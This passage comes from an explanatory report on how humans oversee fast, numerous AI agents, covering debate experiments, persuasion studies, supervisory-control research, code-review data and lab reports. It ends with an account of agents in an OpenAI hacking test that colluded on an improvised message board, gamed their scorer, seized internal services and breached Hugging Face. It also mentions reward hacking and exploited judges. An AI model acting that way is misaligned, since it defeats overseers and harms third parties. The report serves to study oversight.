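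| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| A group of people, with confident votes counting for more | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

Debate clearly helped people, but the single adviser did not. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the people who read debates started below the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing. After the debate, they still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. People overseeing powerful AI with that error rate would approve a lot of bad work.

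Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, though. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone. A company could accept only the confident verdicts, but it would have to send the rest, nearly three quarters of the total, to someone else.

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help. It still made the small model a much worse judge. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, by a worrying amount, though that could have been chance. A company running thousands of agents would have to use AI judges instead of people for most of the agents' output, and a method that works with human judges may fail when a cheap model replaces them.

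Debate might also improve the AI itself. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that models trained through debate are less prone to *reward hacking* than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning high marks without doing what the developers wanted. But in another study they review, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge.

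Simpler forms of help have not solved the problem either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers with access to an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. Giving these people useful additional help proved hard.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An overseer might also close the gap by learning from the system. Chess is a good test of this because programs have played better than any person for years. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached that level by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players do not use and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

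Schut and colleagues first had to find the ideas. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it considers many possible lines of play. They compared the numbers inside its neural network for the line it preferred with those for worse lines, and looked for a simple pattern that was stronger throughout the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

They then removed concepts that would be no use to a student, which was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained the student on positions that illustrated a concept and tested whether it chose the full version's move more often in new positions. Requiring that the student not already know the concept excluded 97.6 percent of candidates. Finally, they kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in grandmasters' games.

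Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were, so they had to infer them from the examples.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Although this appears to waste a move, the pawn's advance exposed Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser ones and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if Black had not advanced the pawn.

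All four players improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before the lesson and in 24 of 51 (47 percent) afterwards. The biggest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call their experiment with grandmasters a proof of concept because it had only four players. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier or because they had started looking for stranger moves. The researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games when teaching an AI student, but not when teaching the grandmasters.

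Still, the result gives some support to the no-leap assumption in a field where AI has been far ahead for a long time. The best human players could learn ideas they had missed after seeing only a few examples. The result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker AI had already learned. Even then, they missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. The study also scored them on whether they agreed with AlphaZero, whereas an overseer needs to notice when the system is wrong.

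Other research suggests that some of what a chess program has learned may be harder to translate. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, inside another model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper stages, which drive its stronger play. The model therefore does not organise its knowledge as people do, though a person might still be able to follow the reasons for its moves.

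### Arguing people out of their views

An overseer who understands an argument can still reach the wrong verdict if the AI is good enough at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

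The strongest human opponents were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

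Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

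The AI therefore beat the debaters by making many more arguments in the same time, and did not need arguments of a higher kind. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, we can't tell which mattered more. But the finding is bad news for people who have to oversee a fast system, especially since the participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

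Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline might not protect an overseer, because her approval takes effect at once, even if she is wrong only briefly.

However, the participants were not overseers, and a policy proposal has no agreed right answer that an AI could talk them out of. The stakes were also low, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to low-stakes persuasion experiments applies here too. In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, and AI persuaded them to give 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did.

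Carro and colleagues come closer to testing whether a judge who starts with the right answer can be talked out of it. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a correct general belief about each topic. It then picked the true statement about 92 percent of the time on its own, but only 75 percent of the time after talking to a single adviser. A debate caused no such drop. Human judges did not become significantly less accurate with a single adviser, but they were only guessing to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

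Judges can also mislead each other. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who started with the right answer abandoned it 16.5 percent of the time, while those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so discussion favored the correct answer. Carro and colleagues think the result for identical copies could challenge the premise of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had reported support for that premise in debates on questions of opinion. A company that has a panel of AI reviewers discuss their verdicts should at least avoid filling it with copies of one model.

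### Separating ability from speed

In Engels and colleagues' games, oversight generally became harder as the opponent's general ability increased, but this is only indirect evidence about overseeing a higher kind of mind. The games matched weak models against less weak ones, and even the strongest opponents could not do anything that would baffle a human expert. Many of the flaws they hid in code would have been obvious to one. AlphaZero is a better example of superior ability, but it was not hiding anything from the grandmasters.

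The experiments also remove most of the difficulty that speed would cause. In the games, the guard could take as long as it needed over each move, and opponents gained nothing by thinking faster. Carro and colleagues limited whole debates to 600 words, which most people can read in less than three minutes. The grandmasters had time to analyse each position in depth. In every case, someone had already chosen what the overseer should look at and had paused the system while she looked. The experiments did not vary the number of opponents either, and in Mafia the guards outnumbered the opponent five to one, whereas a country of geniuses would outnumber its overseers.

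Only Hackenburg and colleagues varied a system's speed while using models of the same ability, and they measured how well it persuaded people, not how well people supervised it. Their 4-point loss on an opinion scale cannot be compared with a 10 percent success rate in a code game. A fair comparison would need the same overseers and the same task. For example, programmers could spend an hour checking one program written by a model much more capable than they are, and another hour checking as many programs as a hundred copies of a model as capable as they are could write in that time. If they missed more of the harmful flaws in the second hour, speed and numbers would be the greater danger for that kind of work.

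## Experiments on people who supervise many or fast machines

Researchers have tested the effects of speed and numbers more directly in experiments on people who supervise robots and aircraft. The supervisor can easily understand what has gone wrong, for example that a robot is stuck behind a rock or an aircraft is heading into a danger zone. The task is hard because there are many machines to watch or because they move quickly. The results are therefore the closest evidence on how people would cope with a workforce that is fast and numerous but no cleverer than they are.

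### How many machines one person can run

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without neglecting any of them. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long the supervisor needs to deal with the machine.

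fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a machine can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes 3 minutes. While it works, the supervisor has time to check ten others, so she can run 11 machines. If the machine works ten times faster but still needs checking after the same amount of work, it can run alone for only 3 minutes. She has time to check just one other, so her fan-out falls from 11 to 2. If it worked 100 times faster, it would need another check after 18 seconds and would spend most of its time waiting.

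The supervisor gets through the same amount of work with 11 slow machines as with 2 fast ones. Either way she makes 20 checks an hour, and each check covers what the original machine does in half an hour, so she can approve ten hours' worth of work an hour. Adding machines or speeding them up doesn't change this. She can approve more only if she checks faster or lets the machines do more work between checks.

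People can safely leave better machines alone for longer, but they will only do so if they trust them. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrusted a robot intervened sooner than they needed to. They also expected each check to take longer as the number of robots grew, because the supervisor has to choose which robot to help and then work out what it was doing. They thought catching up on each robot's situation would probably be the main limit on how many robots one person could supervise, however capable the robots became.

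### Faster robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea in *Fan-out* by holding races. Groups of eight people sat at identical computers, and each person sent 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. The fastest won money. They added the prizes because some volunteers in earlier trials had collected their pay without really trying.

The study measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment. It was 1.46 for simple robots, which stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 for robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles in the maze, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.09. On a smaller screen that forced people to scroll, their fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

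In a further competition, they changed the robots' speed but not their intelligence or controls. They used the simple robots and an intermediate type that bounced off obstacles. The last column of the table shows the number of moving robots multiplied by their speed, a rough measure of how much ground they covered.

| Type of robot | Speed | Average number moving | Number moving × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
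| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bouncing | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bouncing | 6 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
| Bouncing | 12 | 1.82 | 21.8 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

The simple robots behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. When the robots moved three times as fast, people could keep only about a third as many going, so the ground covered hardly changed. At the highest speed, people couldn't keep even one simple robot moving all the time. The bouncing robots did better, but making them five times faster increased the ground covered by only about 80 percent. Part of that gain probably came from people having fewer robots to track, since the estimated effort of dealing with each one fell by more than a quarter.

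These races measured whether people could keep the robots busy, which is easier than checking whether the robots were doing the right thing. The simulated robots never crashed, and when one got stuck it stopped, so its supervisor could see that it needed help. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may instead keep working.

### Problems that nobody noticed

A supervisor may not notice a machine even when it clearly needs attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), 12 people, most of them military personnel or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. The aircraft could fly themselves, but the operators had to change the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so a mission lasting hours fitted into 30 minutes.

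Cummings and Mitchell recorded how long aircraft waited for help. Once an operator had selected an aircraft with a problem, it waited an average of 82 seconds for a solution. Waits in a queue, while the operator dealt with another aircraft, averaged 35 seconds. When the operator had not noticed the problem, the average wait was 264 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

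Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was doing nothing else, so most of the waiting happened when the operator had time to help. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it.

To allow for these delays, Cummings and Mitchell add the time lost in queues and through inattention to the interaction time:

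fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the earlier example, if each slow machine also waited 3 minutes before the supervisor noticed it, her fan-out would drop from 11 to 6. In the aircraft experiment, the correction lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36 percent with the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

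One version of the software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder sessions, operators using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, though, so the differences between versions could be due in large part to who was in each group.

Earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, searched the literature and concluded that each extra vehicle adds less to what a team achieves, until adding another appears to reduce the total. Even at 12 machines per person, Amodei's 50 million geniuses would need more than 4 million supervisors, before allowing for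 their speed.

### Attention and trust

Supervisors also get worse at noticing problems the longer they watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals towards the end of their watches. He had people stare for two hours at a pointer that moved around a blank clock face one step a second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each half-hour after that.

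Double jumps were easy to understand, but people missed them because they were rare and watching for them was dull. Harmful acts would also be rare in the records of agents that nearly always behave well, and looking for them would also be dull.

Giving the watcher a computer to help creates another problem, *automation bias*, in which people rely on the computer instead of looking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an aid that told them, usually correctly, when something needed a response. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable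 instruments in front of them contradicted it.

An AI agent's supervisor is in a similar position, because she often learns what the agent has done from its own account. In the studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small but important errors in its long record of actions. They could also rely on the agent too much if its overall approach looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that showed an overview first and let people expand the details. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

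Finding errors faster helps because shorter checks let one person supervise more machines. The extra confidence is a drawback, because a supervisor who feels surer without being right more often is less likely to check again. In Carro and colleagues' debates, by contrast, confident judges were right more often than hesitant ones.

People can still catch errors that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who made and who caught each error when a person worked with several AI agents on three experiments. In each of two experiments, the person caught 18 percent of the errors the team corrected, excluding the person's own. The agent leading the team caught 18 and 22 percent on the same basis. In the third, the person caught 8 percent and the lead agent 25 percent. The agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, while the person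 noticed when a result made no physical sense. These figures include only errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many went unnoticed.

Trials in which people supervise several AI agents are still small and short. *ParallelPilot* (2026), for example, tested an interface for supervising parallel AI coding sessions with 16 developers, for 80 minutes each. A trial of that length can't show how well people would pay attention after months on the job.

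### Losing the skills that supervision needs

Over months or years, supervisors may also lose the ability to do the work they are checking. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to take over when the automation fails. An operator who rarely does the work by hand gets out of practice, but has to step in when the work is unusually difficult. A factory whose machines almost never fail therefore needs to spend the most on training its operators.

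Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires knowing the work well.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire such knowledge when AI helps them. Through a research programme run by Anthropic, they recruited 52 developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution to both. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

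The developers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percent of the marks available (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 percent). They did not finish significantly faster, because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. However, all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 who worked without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining faults in code, a skill that supervisors of AI-written code especially need. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned it by making mistakes, since the typical developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with AI.

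How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four developers who just had it write the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions.

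If the same pattern held for supervisors, those who got work out of an AI fastest would also learn the least about it. Many people find AI hard to resist. In two early versions of the study, 35 percent and then about 25 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that experts forget what they already know. The assistant was a chatbot that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect learning to suffer more with agents, which leave people less to do, but they did not test this.

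### What carries over to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They bring together research on agents, chatbots and older machines, and report no experiment of their own. Their evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

| How supervision fails | Where the evidence comes from |
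|---|---|
| People approve so many requests that they stop reading them | Accounts from companies and people who use agents |
| People trust an agent's plan, or assume code is correct because it passes tests | A study of experienced developers overseeing coding agents |
| People accept wrong suggestions because a machine made them | Research on older automation and on AI advice |
| People lose track of what the system is doing and can't take over | Older automation, with some accounts from users of coding agents |
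| People lose skills or never develop them | Older automation, chatbots and other AI tools |
| Careless approvals train the AI to produce work that is easy to approve | A prediction |

If the prediction in the last row is correct, a tired supervisor's mistakes would become permanent. Developers often train AI on human approval, so if a supervisor approves whatever sounds fluent, training could reward confident summaries and plans too simple to reveal their problems. The next supervisor would then find it harder to catch mistakes.

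The findings from older automation probably apply to agents to some extent, because they concern human attention, which hasn't changed since Mackworth's day. But a pilot or factory operator usually watches a machine that does one kind of task. An agent can explain itself and answer questions, which might help its supervisor stay involved or persuade her to approve a mistake.

With groups of agents, the supervisor may have less time as well. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight could become overloaded faster than people can intervene. They also warn that communication between agents could drift into forms that people can't read. Supervisors would then be unable to tell what a machine is doing by looking at it, an ability all the robot experiments relied on.

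Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, several of which would slow supervision. A supervisor could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway her. Companies could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. An agent could also finish a whole unit of work before submitting it for review, so the supervisor wouldn't have to keep working out where things stand. But the agent would then do more before anyone checked its work, so the company would need to be able to undo the whole batch.

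People may not welcome these measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each decision could reveal when they have stopped paying attention, but it is also workplace surveillance.

They also propose measuring how well supervision is working by planting known errors in the agents' output and counting how many the reviewers find. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20, she probably misses around 40 percent of similar real errors, and the company can add more checks. It can also move her to other work when her score drops. Planted errors would also keep reviewers alert, since Mackworth's watchers had trouble partly because there was so little to find. But the score applies only to the kinds of error the company plants.

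## What companies running many agents have recorded

Most experiments on supervision last minutes or hours, but software companies have records of AI agents' work covering months and years. These records suit the question well because an experienced programmer, given enough time, could probably understand almost any change the agents make to a program. If people have stopped checking some of this work, its difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason.

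### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers and other developers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged into its software per month. It paid for AI coding tools without limiting how much anyone used them. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

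The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. According to the company's own labels, AI wrote about 90 percent of them.

To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If her output rose by 30 percent and theirs by 10 percent, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly 20 percent. They did not simply compare users with non-users because the early users had already been more productive. They estimated that output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use. At the level of use in April 2026, AI had raised output by 46 percent in their preferred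 estimate. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide trends that they could not attribute to AI with this method.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, given its enthusiasm and unlimited budget. A count of pull requests also doesn't show how valuable the code was. How much of the increase AI caused matters little for oversight, because somebody had to review the extra changes either way.

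### Where the reviewers' attention went

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The number of lines grew even faster because the changes were also larger.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a person's written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
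| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with written comments from reviewers fell from 39 to 21 percent. With 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers, it would have fallen to 19 percent if each reviewer could write only a fixed number of reviews with comments. The median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout. If the total number of reviews per reviewer had also stayed fixed, the share with any human review would have fallen to 43 percent. Reviewers kept it at 68 percent by approving more changes without comment, and the median reviewer's number of these approvals roughly doubled.

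The number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold, while their share of the total roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before the increase, 11 had no human review. By the end, it was producing 310 in the same time, and about 99 of those had none. Late in the study, it also began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

Reviewers did not treat AI's work more casually than other work. He et al. compared AI-written changes with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers apparently had too little time for all the changes, whether AI or people had written them.

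So far, the company has no clear sign that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than to submit a new feature.

But people undo a change only when they notice something wrong with it, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues therefore treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out that quality suffered. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The data fits both explanations, and it provides very little evidence about rare sabotage, which would hardly affect the averages.

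### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, also measured how people review code in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. They found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests, which is a minimum because many people leave no trace.

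Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappears if each contributor, rather than each change, counts equally.

A few prolific contributors could produce such a gap. Suppose one programmer submits 200 AI-written changes and colleagues review half of them, while 20 others submit ten each and colleagues review 80 percent. Colleagues then review 65 percent of all changes, but the average of the programmers' individual review rates is 79 percent. This explanation fits the finding by He and colleagues that the same developer's changes were as likely to get a human review whether or not AI had written them.

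Human review fell short most clearly for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes and had at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed less than 30 percent of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40 percent. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume, so some may not have used AI.

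Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46 percent for other changes.

A fall in comments per line doesn't have to mean that reviewers understood less. If a reviewer writes four comments on a 200-line change, and later four on a 400-line change, her rate halves even if she read both with equal care. The extra lines may be routine tests that need no discussion. An AI reviewer may have found the simple mistakes before she looked, or she may have learned how the change worked by questioning the agent that wrote it. None of this would show up in her comments. A reviewer can also leave many comments about variable names without understanding what the program does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a falling rate nor a steady one proves how well reviewers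 understood the code, and they would use such figures to decide which work to audit.

### What developers check and what they skip

Interviews can reveal some of what comment counts miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

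These developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and drafted a plan with it. They also divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They reviewed the result after the agent finished.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the small tasks ended quickly. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

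How carefully developers read the agents' code depended on what it was for. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues had to make decisions based on exactly what the code did. Others let agents work almost without restriction on prototypes meant only for demonstrations.

Developers were slow to read even simple code. They found it harder to understand code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

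To save time, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts can fail if the agent departs from its plan or if the tests, which the agent has sometimes written itself, miss something important.

The study was small and relied on what people said about their own habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the release of models that many programmers considered a large advance. Developers who now give agents longer tasks have more reason to monitor them, but also much more activity to follow.

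### What the laboratories report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the most advanced models, all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In a June report, Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. It also predicted that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not review code as fast as its model Claude produced it.

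When the company that He and colleagues studied met the same bottleneck, it handed more of the reviewing to AI. A bottleneck like this would protect oversight if it stayed in place, since nothing could go ahead until somebody had reviewed it.

Some AI lab employees describe a similar change. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that people were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing.

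Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which companies adopt AI. On the third step, where he placed Anthropic, automatic reviews check the agents' work and people deal only with exceptions. On the fourth, which he said Anthropic was pushing towards, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that anybody understands the result. Similarly, when Anthropic counts how much of its AI research Claude "leads", a person has to approve the work but doesn't have to show that she understands it.

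Bodkin and colleagues chose these statements to support their case for audits, and a few employees' remarks cannot show how a whole company works. AI companies may also benefit if people believe their models do most of the work. Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading laboratory had published measures of how well its people understand what the agents produce. Outsiders therefore have better evidence about code review at an anonymous software company than at the laboratories with the most capable agents.

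### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company before anyone at OpenAI realised what they were doing. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible.

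Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents, and began leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. They worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, an average of nearly ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

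People had several chances to intervene, according to the two companies' accounts and METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a hacking test | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
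| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal service, which they had also taken control of | Staff took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July and did not notice the new board |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Continued to operate inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible |
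| 19–20 July | Gained further control of OpenAI's systems | OpenAI responded to an alert, stopped the tests and linked its agents to the attack |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. By then, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

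The volume of activity does not fully explain the delay. OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May and again on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or how important it was. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Hiring more people to read transcripts would not have helped if their findings had not reached those leaders.

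OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its employees' everyday coding agents and not on research tests. It has since extended them to training and testing. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this assessment when it already knew what to look for, but the claim suggests that an AI monitor could have detected the danger in time from the agents' written reasoning.

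The company also changed what happens after a serious alert. On 27 June, staff investigated and then let the test continue. Now they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Like a trading halt, this lets people stop the agents before understanding what is going on.

### What investigators could reconstruct

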